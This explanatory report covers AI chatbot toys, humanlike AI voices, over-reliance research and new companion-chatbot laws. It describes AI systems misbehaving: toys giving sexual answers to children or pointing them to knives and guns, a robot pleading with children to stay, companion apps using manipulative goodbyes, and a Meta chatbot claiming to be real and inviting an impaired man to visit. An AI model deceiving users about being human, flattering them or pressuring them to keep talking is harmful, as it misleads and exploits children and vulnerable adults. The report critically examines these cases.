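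FoloToy suspended sales of its Kumma bear after the 2025 tests, and the bear now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that Miko 3 was also less likely to protest when researchers ended a conversation. Parents could also switch its chatbot off completely. Public criticism seems to have helped in these cases, but not with the Alilo bunny. Its maker promised a detailed review in December 2025 after testers reported explicit answers, but the toy gave such answers again in 2026.

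When NBC News ran its own tests, the Contixo AI Pixie Paw, a plush cat for children as young as three, described firing squads and massacres to reporters, according to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026). The GoLabs panda explained where a gun might be in a home and mentioned the key to a lockbox.

*UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026), published by the news outlet Byline Times, reports that campaigners found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. The most serious finding concerned a plush bunny sold on Amazon and eBay. When an adult from Alliance 4 Children spoke to it as a young child would, it gave sexual replies, including a suggestion that a child could consent to sexual touching. The government said it was urgently investigating, and Amazon began removing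 the toy after Byline Times asked about it.

*UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026), a follow-up published three weeks later, quotes another campaign group, Set@16, as saying that the bunny was off sale for only about 48 hours. According to the headline, a toy also repeated a request for a child to jump off a balcony. Repeating someone else's words is a different failure from suggesting the jump unprompted, but a young child may not be able to tell them apart.

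Online listings make the age labels on these toys hard to trust. A coalition of more than 155 groups and experts found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026) reports that many listings had "for kids 3+" in the title but age settings of 16 to 18. One plush bunny for ages three and up connected to chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13.

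By early December, Amazon had removed several brands' AI toys and said that sellers would need advance approval. It removed toys from Miko and Curio as well as the makers of the panda and the Alilo bunny, so the removals did not simply follow the test results. New York and California have passed temporary bans on many such toys.

### Where the voice itself could matter

Directions to a knife drawer would be just as dangerous in a robotic voice or on a screen. The remedy is a better filter, or a toy without an open-ended chatbot.

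Other failures came from using speech to operate the toys. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game for users aged 17 and over, and began to talk about it. Grok listened whenever it was on and several times joined conversations that nobody had meant it to hear. Better speech recognition or a push-to-talk button would address these problems without changing the toys' voices.

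The voice's effect is harder to judge in the goodbyes, because Miko 3 combined it with pleading words, a frightened face and body movements. "I would feel very sad if you went away" might affect a child more in a warm voice than in a flat one, but no tester compared the two.

The case for changing a toy's voice is strongest when the toy imitates someone the child knows. The seller of the British bunny advertised voice cloning, so that the toy could speak as the child's parent or guardian, and Verghese reports the same feature in several American listings. Corriveau and Harris found that young children can be loyal to people they know, so a toy that sounds like a child's mother might gain trust that a stranger's voice would not, however natural it sounded. Nobody has tested this with these toys, but a company could drop the cloning feature and keep a clear, pleasant voice with very little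 loss of accessibility.

A toy's tone of voice may also affect whether children believe it. The Week's *Why AI-powered toys are ringing alarm bells* describes a toy called Miiloo that lowered its voice when asked whether Taiwan is a country, then called the island an inalienable part of China. Zhang and colleagues found that a slightly slower, lower voice made adults much more likely to accept a false answer. A single remark from Miiloo can't show that its tone would persuade a child, or that anyone designed it to.

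### Cloned voices and fraud against older people

Criminals can also use voice cloning to phone someone while posing as a relative who urgently needs money. Murray and colleagues cite an expert who says a three-second recording is now enough to copy a voice, which is one reason they worry about toys that record children.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints for 2025, with reported losses of nearly $21 billion. About 22,000 of the complaints involved AI, with losses of about $893 million. That total combines cloned voices with other uses of AI, such as fake videos and written messages, so it doesn't show how much people lost to cloned voices alone.

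Victims also have trouble telling whether a voice was cloned. Someone fooled by a good clone may never suspect AI, which would make the count too low. But criminals impersonated grandchildren long before voice cloning, often by sobbing over a bad phone line, and victims of that older trick may now inflate the count by assuming they heard a clone.

People aged 60 and over filed about 201,000 complaints across all kinds of internet crime and reported losing about $7.7 billion. They filed a fifth of all complaints but reported 37% of the losses. Their average loss was about $38,000 per complaint, compared with about $16,000 for everyone else, including people who gave no age. Older people make up roughly a quarter of the American population, so they do not appear to complain unusually often. Their average loss may be higher because they have more savings to lose, though a few very large losses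 can also raise an average a great deal.

These figures can't show whether older people are more easily deceived by a cloned voice. Herrmann and Cui found that older listeners are worse at recognising synthetic speech, which makes it plausible that they are, but a frightened parent of 40 might do no better with a clone of their child's voice.

This kind of fraud is also a poor reason to give assistants a machine-like voice. Criminals choose the voice they use, so making Alexa sound robotic would not stop them from cloning a grandson's voice. People used to robotic assistants might even be slightly more likely to assume that any natural voice is human.

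### A man who took a written chatbot for a woman

In August 2025, the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. He had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot made by Meta. It repeatedly assured him it was real, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. His family tried to stop him, but he set out to catch a train, fell and injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

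The chatbot communicated only in text, which shows that a vulnerable adult can mistake a machine for a person, and act on the mistake, without hearing a humanlike voice. Text with a woman's name and picture was enough. The conversation also included a notice that AI generated the messages, but the notice did not protect him.

A voice might have made things worse, but a plainly mechanical one might also have reminded him that he was talking to a machine. The text gave him no such reminder, because a chatbot's message looks the same on a screen as a message from a friend.

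### What case reports can establish

One transcript is enough to show that a filter can fail. If a company promises that its toy never helps a child find matches, a single reply pointing the child to the kitchen drawer disproves it. The New Jersey case also disproved the idea that a written notice is enough for everybody.

These tests give only a rough idea of how often such things happen. Two of PIRG's seven toys gave explicit answers in 2026, but even if the researchers had picked them at random, the true share among all AI toys could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. Murray and colleagues also point out that the same toy may answer the same question differently the next time. Companies can change the AI inside a toy remotely, as Verghese notes, so a toy tested in November may behave better or worse by Christmas.

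Testers also don't talk like children. Parents in a University of Cambridge study said that children often struggled to converse with a toy called Gabbo, according to The Week. A four-year-old who can't get a toy to follow the conversation may never reach the long exchanges in which filters weakened. But a child may also say things that no adult tester would think of. In the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, George Looker, who runs the children's charity Babyzone, calls for products tested "with real children in mind".

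Case reports are weakest as evidence about whether a different voice would have prevented the harm, because each case happened only once, with one voice or no voice. Researchers could test the less dangerous behaviour directly by giving one toy two equally clear voices, one humanlike and one machine-like, and having it make the same mild protest whenever a child says goodbye. If children stayed longer when the toy used the humanlike voice, that would be evidence that the voice adds to the effect of the words.

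## Tests of protective measures

The best-tested protections change what an AI says or how easily people can check it, rather than how its voice sounds. Most tests used text and healthy adults, so the results may not apply to a child with a talking toy or a blind person with a phone. Protections can also burden listeners more than readers, because listeners have to sit through warnings that readers can skip.

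### Making AI voices sound artificial

Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, propose that every talking AI pass its speech through a ring modulator, the device used to create the Daleks' voices in *Doctor Who*. People would then recognise a machine within about a second, in any language.

A ring modulator multiplies the voice by a steady tone. This replaces each frequency in the voice with two others, one higher and one lower by the frequency of the tone. With a 30 Hz tone, for example, a 200 Hz component is replaced by components at 170 and 230 Hz. The frequencies in a spoken vowel are normally multiples of the voice's pitch, such as 100, 200 and 300 Hz for a pitch of 100 Hz. The new frequencies break that pattern, which makes the voice sound metallic.

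Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone between 30 and 80 Hz with an amplitude of at least 20%. These settings would keep most of the original voice. If 20% means that the loudness rises and falls by a fifth, each added frequency component is a tenth as strong as the original, and the listener hears a rapid flutter.

Schneier and Raghavan write that the modulator leaves speech intelligible, but they cite no listening test. Their claim is plausible for someone with good hearing at normal speed, because vowels depend on broad peaks in the frequency spectrum that a 30 Hz shift barely moves. People with cochlear implants might have more trouble, because implants convey speech largely through changes in loudness, and the modulator adds more of them. Blind people who listen to fast speech might also struggle. At the highest speeds they followed in Moos and Trouvain's experiment, the loudness of speech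 rises and falls almost as fast as a 30 Hz flutter, so the two could blur together. A reader who commented on Schneier and Raghavan's essay found such voices grating, which would matter most to people who listen all day.

Even a perfectly clear robotic voice might not reduce over-reliance, because most people who ask Alexa a question already know they are talking to a machine. In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' symptom-checker experiment, the voice made no detectable difference to how often people changed their diagnosis, although the machine-like voice was much less robotic than a Dalek's. The modulator would be most useful on unexpected phone calls from companies. It might particularly help older listeners, who have more trouble recognising synthetic speech. Schneier and Raghavan accept that scammers would not use it.

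In *Promoting xenomorphic patient-facing AIs*, Milford, Herger and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that medical AI should seem almost alien. The AI they imagine has an abnormally large head, four arms, three eyes and scaly skin, and speaks fluently in a plainly non-human voice. They argue that the relationship between doctor and patient affects health and depends on both being human, so a machine should not compete for the doctor's role. They also think an alien design would avoid the eeriness of an almost-human machine and carry over fewer prejudices about gender and race.

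Milford and colleagues present no experiment. They concede that a vulnerable patient might find the alien monstrous, and that people would probably attribute a mind to it anyway. Rather than trying to prevent attachment, they compare the alien to a therapy animal and hope that patients will form close, healthy bonds with it, so a patient could become dependent on the alien too. A blind patient couldn't see the arms and scales, so only the voice would show that the doctor is a machine.

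In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make the milder suggestion that some AI voices could stop short of fully copying human intonation. They suggest that designers be most careful in settings such as medicine, therapy and companionship. But medicine is also where listeners most need to catch every word, so any change to the voice there should leave stress and pauses intact.

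### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

People can mistake a chatbot for a person if nobody tells them what it is. In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human* (2026), Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues studied 92 American women aged 26 to 70 who had exchanged text messages about heart attacks with a chatbot. It introduced itself as HeartBot but never said it was an AI. In a later survey, 34% of the women said they had been texting a human.

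The women who made this mistake were about the same age on average as those who did not (46.3 and 45.6), and recent experience with chatbots made no detectable difference. Those who made the mistake rated the messages only slightly more effective (5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6), a difference that chance could easily explain. The study supports a clear announcement at the start, but because everyone used the same chatbot, it can't show what an announcement would have changed.

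Knowing that an adviser is a machine doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. The AI may have argued better, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that the adviser is a machine. But if people expect machines to be good with facts, reminding them that they are talking to one could make them trust it more.

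Repeated reminders that a chatbot is not human are meant instead to stop people from becoming attached. University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who argue that research does not support using them this way. People in relationships with chatbots already know that their companion is not human. Some confide in it because a machine won't mock them or tell others at school, and confiding tends to bring people closer. A reminder could also make an isolated person feel more alone. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the most extreme case, it could encourage someone to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot.

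These dangers have been hypothesized but not measured. They concern people who knowingly seek a chatbot's company, and would not apply to someone with dementia who has forgotten that the voice is a machine. That person may need frequent reminders, while a lonely teenager may need to be spared them at the most emotional moments.

Explaining more fully how an assistant works may not make users feel more distant from it either. Freire and colleagues cite a study in which students spent a week learning to program Alexa. Afterwards, the students thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they did not see it as significantly less humanlike. Freire and colleagues also describe the philosopher Jonathan Birch's suggestion that chatbots regularly invite users to change the chatbot's personality settings. A voice assistant could do this by repeating a sentence in two different voices,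 so a blind user could hear that its character is adjustable.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

People rely much less on answers that sound doubtful. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

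Expressing doubt helps only if an assistant does it more often when it is wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and people follow 80% of the answers it gives confidently and 40% of those it expresses doubt about. If it always sounds confident, they follow 8 wrong answers and 72 right ones. If it expresses doubt about 20 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones, they follow about 5 wrong answers and 67 right ones. If the 20 are random, they follow about 7 wrong answers and 65 right ones.

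*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of displaying an AI's uncertainty. Its 192 participants answered eight medical questions using written AI responses, half of which were wrong. One group saw a bar showing uncertainty about the whole response, another a diagram of the AI's reasoning with a score for each step, and a third the response with uncertain words highlighted in red. The rest saw no uncertainty information.

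None of the displays improved accuracy, and people accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they saw. Highlighting raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People clicked on sources in about 32% of cases with the diagram and 56% without a display, perhaps because the diagram itself looked like a check. Villavicencio and colleagues think the displays may have failed because AI models tend to be overconfident even when wrong.

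Wording may work better than graphics. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. Protections may therefore conflict, because removing the word "I" to make an assistant less humanlike might weaken its warnings.

*Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) tested spoken uncertainty by asking 218 people, more than half of them under 35, to decide whether to salt roads that might freeze. Salting cost $1,000 of an imaginary budget, and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $3,000, so salting made sense when the chance of freezing was at least one in three. Some people read forecasts containing phrases such as "might be around", and others heard the same words in one of six synthetic voices. The voices slowed down and dropped slightly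 in pitch on the cautious words.

Listeners made fewer rational decisions and more risky ones than readers, yet they were slightly more confident (85.5 compared with 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100). Their decisions did not differ significantly by which voice they heard. The researchers appear to have treated each person's 12 decisions as independent, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Every forecast was cautious, so the experiment can't show whether caution helped listeners.

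The problem was probably memory, since each forecast lasted about 30 seconds and contained five temperatures, and most people played it only once. A spoken warning should therefore be short and come just before the doubtful fact, as in "I'm not sure about the number. It looks like 8 milligrams."

MacLeod and colleagues provide a little evidence from visually impaired people, who trusted mismatched captions slightly less when the wording stressed the chance of error. Biswas and Lin found that in everyday text conversations, an AI's expressions of uncertainty were associated with slightly more requests for evidence or confirmation, relative to outright disagreement. But they observed existing conversations, so the association may arise because users ask more questions about the subjects on which an AI is unsure.

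Tone of voice could convey some of the warning. People in doubt pause more, speak more slowly and let their pitch rise at the end, according to *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026). In *Look at Me When I Talk to You* (2021), researchers who observed Alexa users thought its definite tone made the users slower to notice its mistakes. However, hesitation would make a voice more humanlike, and screen-reader users who speed up the speech might miss the pauses. Older synthesisers already change their voice to signal formatting, so they could also lower the pitch for an uncertain word.

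### Making people decide or check first

Some systems have users commit to an answer, or wait, before they see the AI's advice. Biswas and Lin cite research suggesting that such steps can reduce over-reliance but take more effort. Answering first is not enough by itself. In experiments by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues and by Colombatto and colleagues, people who answered first still switched about half the time when the advice contradicted them.

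Telling people the correct answer after each discussion makes a larger difference. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four discussions, some people had an AI that always argued for the right answer and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the reliable AI persuaded people 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to distrust an AI that was consistently wrong.

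The discussions were in text, and the participants in the first experiment were students with an average age of about 22. But the result is directly relevant to blind people, who often can't see whether an AI described something correctly. They could get feedback by practising on things they already know, as some of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed advised. The practice would have to include items the AI often gets wrong, because Jones and colleagues found that reliance started high and fell only when people saw mistakes.

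The best evidence from one of the groups at issue comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that blind and low-vision people pointed out more unreliable claims when they could compare several AI descriptions. An assistant could give such a comparison aloud in one sentence, such as "Two readings say 6 milligrams and one says 8." Judging first may also have made children more sceptical in Liu and colleagues' biology game, but the study did not test the game without that step.

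Users must be able to carry out any checking step. "Please read the label to confirm" is useless to a blind person, and an extra screen that a screen reader doesn't announce may block them completely. An assistant could instead offer to scan the barcode or call a sighted helper, and accept a spoken yes or a double tap as confirmation. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the AI answers they analysed referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. A spoken address is of little use, so a voice assistant should offer to read out the relevant sentence from its source.

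Checking every answer would exhaust someone who asks fifty questions a day, so it makes more sense to reserve these steps for risky questions, such as those about doses or payments, although an assistant will sometimes fail to recognise one.

### Less social wording

The strongest evidence on attachment comes from a four-week randomised trial with 2,028 British adults. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences. Participants talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

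People who used the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended (6.0 points more out of 100 than with the colder versions), felt more understood (10.3 points) and relied on the AI slightly more (2.7 points). They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. They found the AI no more helpful, and their emotional health and social connections were no better. People rated the warmer versions as more engaging by 11 points in the first conversation, but by only 4 in the twentieth.

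Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, not the warmest one. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little cooler than that version, so making it cooler still should reduce attachment. But among people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

The topic mattered more than the wording for some outcomes. Discussing emotional and personal matters instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of a warmer style. The trial measured reliance with a questionnaire and did not test whether people followed wrong advice. It also did not vary the voice or include children.

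The effects of individual words are less consistent. Freire and colleagues report that people did not anthropomorphize Cohn and colleagues' chatbot more overall when it said "I" instead of "the system". Removing "I" would also be difficult because so much of the text used to train AI models is in the first person, as the technology ethicist Joanna Bryson points out in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026).

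Flattery and pleading look like better targets. Of the persuasive strategies in Jones and colleagues' conversations, flattery was most strongly linked with success. Freire and colleagues describe an audit by De Freitas and colleagues, which found companion apps that used manipulative messages to keep people talking after they said goodbye. One app, Flourish, did not, which shows that a company can leave such messages out. Leaving them out would also stop a toy such as Miko 3 from pleading with a child to stay.

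Plainer wording can even help people who listen to answers. A 12-word pleasantry takes four seconds at 180 words a minute, or more than three minutes over 50 answers. But some phrases that seem merely polite are useful. A blind user who hears "I'm still looking" knows that the system hasn't crashed. Warmth can also encourage people to use a service at all. *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism* links greetings, thanks and similar phrases to greater trust in health assistants.

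### Time limits and break reminders

Limits on use assume that attachment grows with exposure. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, people who used ChatGPT more were more dependent on it, but they had chosen how much to use it. Kirk and colleagues provide a closer comparison, having given another 1,506 people a single conversation with one of the five versions and questioned them a month later. The AI's warmth had no detectable effect on their interest in a future AI companion, but it raised interest by 5.8 points among people who had talked to it for a month.

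The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of conversations, and nobody in the longer trial received a reminder or had to stop early. Less use was not clearly healthier, since people who discussed politics with the AI for a month ended with slightly better emotional health than people who talked to it once.

The effects in this trial came from five to ten minutes of conversation a day. New York's rules for AI companions require a reminder after every three hours of continuous use, so these participants would never have received one. A limit on the number of days might do more, but it could also interrupt a useful routine.

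A limit that covers a whole device could seriously harm a blind person who uses the same assistant to read post, check food labels and find a bus stop. Companies could apply limits only to companionship and open-ended chat, and never cut off a task halfway through. An assistant would also have to finish its sentence before suggesting a break, since a spoken interruption can make a listener lose the answer.

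### Warnings that work without sight

Many proposed warnings assume that users can see. Freire and colleagues suggest an obviously artificial picture, an information button and a banner that reports low confidence. None of these would exist on a smart speaker, and a screen reader on a phone might skip them, as one did with the safety warning in ChatGPT's live video chat.

Speech is the simplest replacement because users don't have to learn a code. After users learn its meaning, a short tone could mark an AI's turn in a call or an answer that needs checking. Designers should avoid very high tones, which many older people can't hear. A phone could also use one vibration for "AI speaking" and two for "check this", but this wouldn't help someone across the room from a speaker, or someone with little feeling in their hands. Deafblind users may need the full warning on a braille display. A tone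 can't explain what is uncertain, so users should be able to ask for details.

The table ranks the measures by how strong the evidence for them is, not by how important they might prove to be.

| Rank and measure | Evidence of protection | Tests with speech or the groups at issue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feedback and easier checking | Good evidence from text that feedback helps people resist unreliable advice | Blind and low-vision screen-reader users found more errors when they could compare descriptions |
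| 2. Less social wording | Good evidence of less attachment, but little on over-reliance | A very small text-based test with children, and ratings of spoken wording by older adults |
| 3. Expressing uncertainty | Good evidence that doubtful wording lowers reliance, but three visual displays did not improve accuracy | One speech experiment without a confident version, and a small drop in trust among visually impaired people |
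| 4. Saying that it is an AI | Likely to prevent mistaken identity, with no good evidence of less attachment | A programming course with Alexa did not make students feel more distant from it |
| 5. Time limits and break reminders | Indirect evidence from how much people used an AI | Some voice users in the OpenAI–MIT trial, but no test of a limit |
| 6. An artificial voice | Mostly argument, and no detectable effect on changes of diagnosis | Speech experiments with adults, but none with a ring modulator |

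## Laws that set defaults by age or by use

Lawmakers in China, the United States and the European Union have begun to regulate AI companions. Their rules depend on the user's age or the purpose of the service. None of the laws in this table specifies how human a voice may sound.

| Law | In force | Whom it covers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors and older people | No virtual partners or relatives for minors, and a reminder every two hours |
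| New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | Users of any age | A notice that the companion is not human |
| New York features law | 1 January 2027 | Under-18s | No flattery, claims of friendship or other "unsafe" features |
| New York toy ban | 22 February 2027, for five years | Children aged 12 and under | No toys with companion chatbots |
| California toy ban | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | Under-16s | No toys with companion chatbots |
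| California's Adam's Law | Mostly from 1 July 2027 | Under-18s | Time limits and no long-term memory unless a parent changes the settings |
| EU AI Act | Exploitation ban, 2 February 2025; notice duty, 2 August 2026 | Everyone, including people vulnerable because of age or disability | No harmful exploitation, and a notice that the user is dealing with AI |
| European Accessibility Act | 28 June 2025 | Disabled people | Listed products and services must be accessible |

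### China's rules on AI companionship

China's Interim Measures come closest to a general law on humanlike AI. Five government agencies published them on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuous emotional interaction.

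The word "continuous" is new. The December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered emotional interaction through text, pictures, audio or video and did not require it to be continuous. Both versions cover an AI girlfriend that communicates only by text, but not a weather service with a lifelike voice.

Companies must provide a special mode for minors and may not offer them virtual partners or relatives. The draft would also have stopped companies from simulating an older user's relatives. The final text limits the ban on virtual relatives to minors and requires companies to give older users guidance and risk warnings.

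There are good arguments for both approaches. A widow whose son works abroad may enjoy talking to an imitation of him while fully understanding what it is. Zou and Huang found that lonelier older adults felt more empathy with AI characters in family roles, but feeling empathy is not the same as being harmed. But a person with dementia may forget a warning within minutes, and a written notice did not protect the New Jersey man who set out to meet a chatbot.

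An age limit treats these two people alike. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), a journal article, criticizes the measures for identifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion and recommends also considering users' mental condition. Considering mental condition fits the evidence on older adults better than a rule based on age, but a company would have to ask users about their mental health or infer it from their conversations, which many people would find more intrusive than a warning.

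The measures also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and let users end a conversation by voice command. The voice command helps people who can't see an exit button. The reminder helps them only if the service speaks it, but the draft suggested pop-up windows. Two hours is also far longer than the daily conversations in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

The measures exempt uses such as customer service and education. An app that only reads labels aloud would probably fall outside them too, because it offers no continuous emotional interaction. A general assistant is harder to classify, since the same person may use it both to read the post and to talk about a bereavement.

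Other Chinese rules deal more directly with synthetic speech. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of China's AI rules, lists speech generation among the technologies covered by regulations in force since January 2023. It also lists a 2022 rule that recommendation services must offer a mode for minors and adapt their services for older people. Since September 2025, separate labelling rules have required companies to mark AI-generated audio, for example with a spoken notice or a rhythmic signal. These labels add a sound to the recording but don't make the voice itself less human. In an interactive service, a company may instead use a visible mark on the interface, which a blind listener could miss.

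### Bans on chatbot toys

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys on 24 November 2026 (King, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*). The ban starts on 22 February 2027, 90 days after signing, so shops can still sell the toys at Christmas 2026.

New York's law *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (New York State Assembly, 2026) prohibits making, distributing or selling a children's toy that contains an "AI companion". The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that anyone was hurt. There is some doubt about whether shops can be penalized, because the ban applies to anyone who sells such a toy, but the penalty clause mentions only operators, meaning those who operate or provide the AI companion in it.

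New York uses the federal product-safety definition of a toy, which covers products that the manufacturer designed or intended for a child of 12 or under to play with. Advertising and packaging count as evidence of that intention, so a company couldn't easily avoid the law by giving a plush rabbit an age setting of 16 to 18, as some Amazon sellers did, while advertising it for three-year-olds.

The definition of an AI companion, which comes from the state's 2025 companion law, may leave a larger gap. It covers systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions or preferences, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. The law joins these with "and", so a system apparently has to do all three to qualify.

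The ban might not have covered the Miko 3 robot, because PIRG found in 2025 that its memory was poor. A manufacturer could try to avoid the ban by removing a toy's memory and stopping it from asking emotional questions. The toy would be less likely to encourage attachment, but it could still tell a child where to find the knives.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a similar ban on 10 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), covers physical products "designed, marketed, or manufactured for use in play by children under 16". It sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws passed this year. It expires on 1 January 2031.

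California's definition of a companion chatbot is broader than New York's. It covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It excludes stand-alone smart speakers that do not sustain a relationship and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response. An ordinary Echo that sets timers would fit that exclusion, but a newer assistant that remembers a child's worries might not.

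The bill's author argues that the ban is needed to give safety rules time to catch up. The argument appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), which analyzes an earlier version of the bill that would have covered toys for anyone under 18. The committee also notes that three of the four toys PIRG tested in 2025 relied on some version of ChatGPT, although OpenAI bars children under 13 from using its models. Under the law, someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

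Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the bill bans a toy with filters and parental controls on the same terms as one with no protection. The think tank argues that this removes any reason for manufacturers to compete on safety. The criticism is fair, because neither state offers a test that a toy could pass to return to the shops early. But the record of toys on open sale is also discouraging, since bad publicity led to improvements in some of them but not in the Alilo bunny.

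Neither ban has an exception for toys that help disabled children. A child who can't use a touchscreen might be able to squeeze a talking bear, and a blind child might get more from the bear than from a toy with a screen. Nobody has shown that open-ended chatbot toys provide such benefits, so it's hard to know how much these children would lose. An exception for devices that a therapist or teacher recommends would have reduced the risk of depriving them of a helpful toy, though companies might have abused the exception.

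The bans target open-ended conversation, where the product tests found most of the danger, rather than humanlike voices. Talking toys with fixed scripts remain legal, so a storytelling toy that spoke in an actress's recorded voice, as the Tega robot did, could stay on sale. A companion chatbot would be banned even if it sounded robotic.

### Chatbots for under-18s

New York's features law applies to chatbots on phones and computers. Governor Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, according to *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026). The law's text, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve kinds of feature that companies may not offer minors, including flattery, emotional appeals, unprompted questions about feelings, and statements implying a personal or professional relationship. Each violation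 can cost a company up to $25,000.

One item might apply to how a voice sounds. It bars companies from letting a chatbot produce output "suggesting" that it is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions", and the law covers systems that communicate through "writing or sound". A sigh or an audible breath could suggest that a chatbot is alive. The attorney general can also add design features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. The law isn't in force yet, so no court has decided whether a voice alone could violate it. A cautious company might still remove the breaths from the voice it gives teenagers.

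Adam's Law in California seems less likely to have that effect. It requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "claiming" to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human, and the sound of a breath is not really a claim. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the full text.

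Adam's Law sets its defaults by age. From July 2027, a companion chatbot must stop after an hour of continuous use and after two hours in a day. It must not send push notifications or carry memories between conversations, though the memory rules are somewhat looser for those aged 16 and 17. Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these settings. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law.

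The time limits could be a problem for disabled teenagers. The Assembly committee says that general systems such as ChatGPT can also be companion chatbots. A blind 15-year-old who used one to describe worksheets for 25 minutes in each of five lessons would pass the daily limit before going home. A parent could raise the limit, but a teenager with absent or uninterested parents could not. The law exempts chatbots that universities provide only for education, but it has no matching exemption for schools.

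New York sets no time limit, but a chatbot there may not use information about a minor's health or personal life that it learned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. Read literally, this rule could stop an assistant from remembering that a minor is blind, and the minor might have to explain in every session that directions like "the red button on the left" don't help. California avoids most of this problem by allowing a chatbot to remember user preferences and device settings. New York's attorney general could clarify in regulations that this is allowed there too.

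The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objects more broadly to an earlier version of New York's features bill, arguing that it would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, including educational ones. The law as passed prohibits features rather than whole products, so a chatbot could still explain algebra or read a label to a 15-year-old. But some companies may find it cheaper to exclude minors than to build a separate version for them, and a disabled teenager would then lose the useful functions along with the risky ones.

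### Age checks and disabled adults

Rules for minors can also inconvenience adults. In New York, a company must use an approved method to confirm that a user is an adult before offering the restricted features. It must provide more than one method, including at least one that avoids government identification or preserves anonymity. The law doesn't require a method that works without sight. Blind people can have difficulty lining up their face or an identity card with a camera, and an adult who fails the check may be limited to the children's version.

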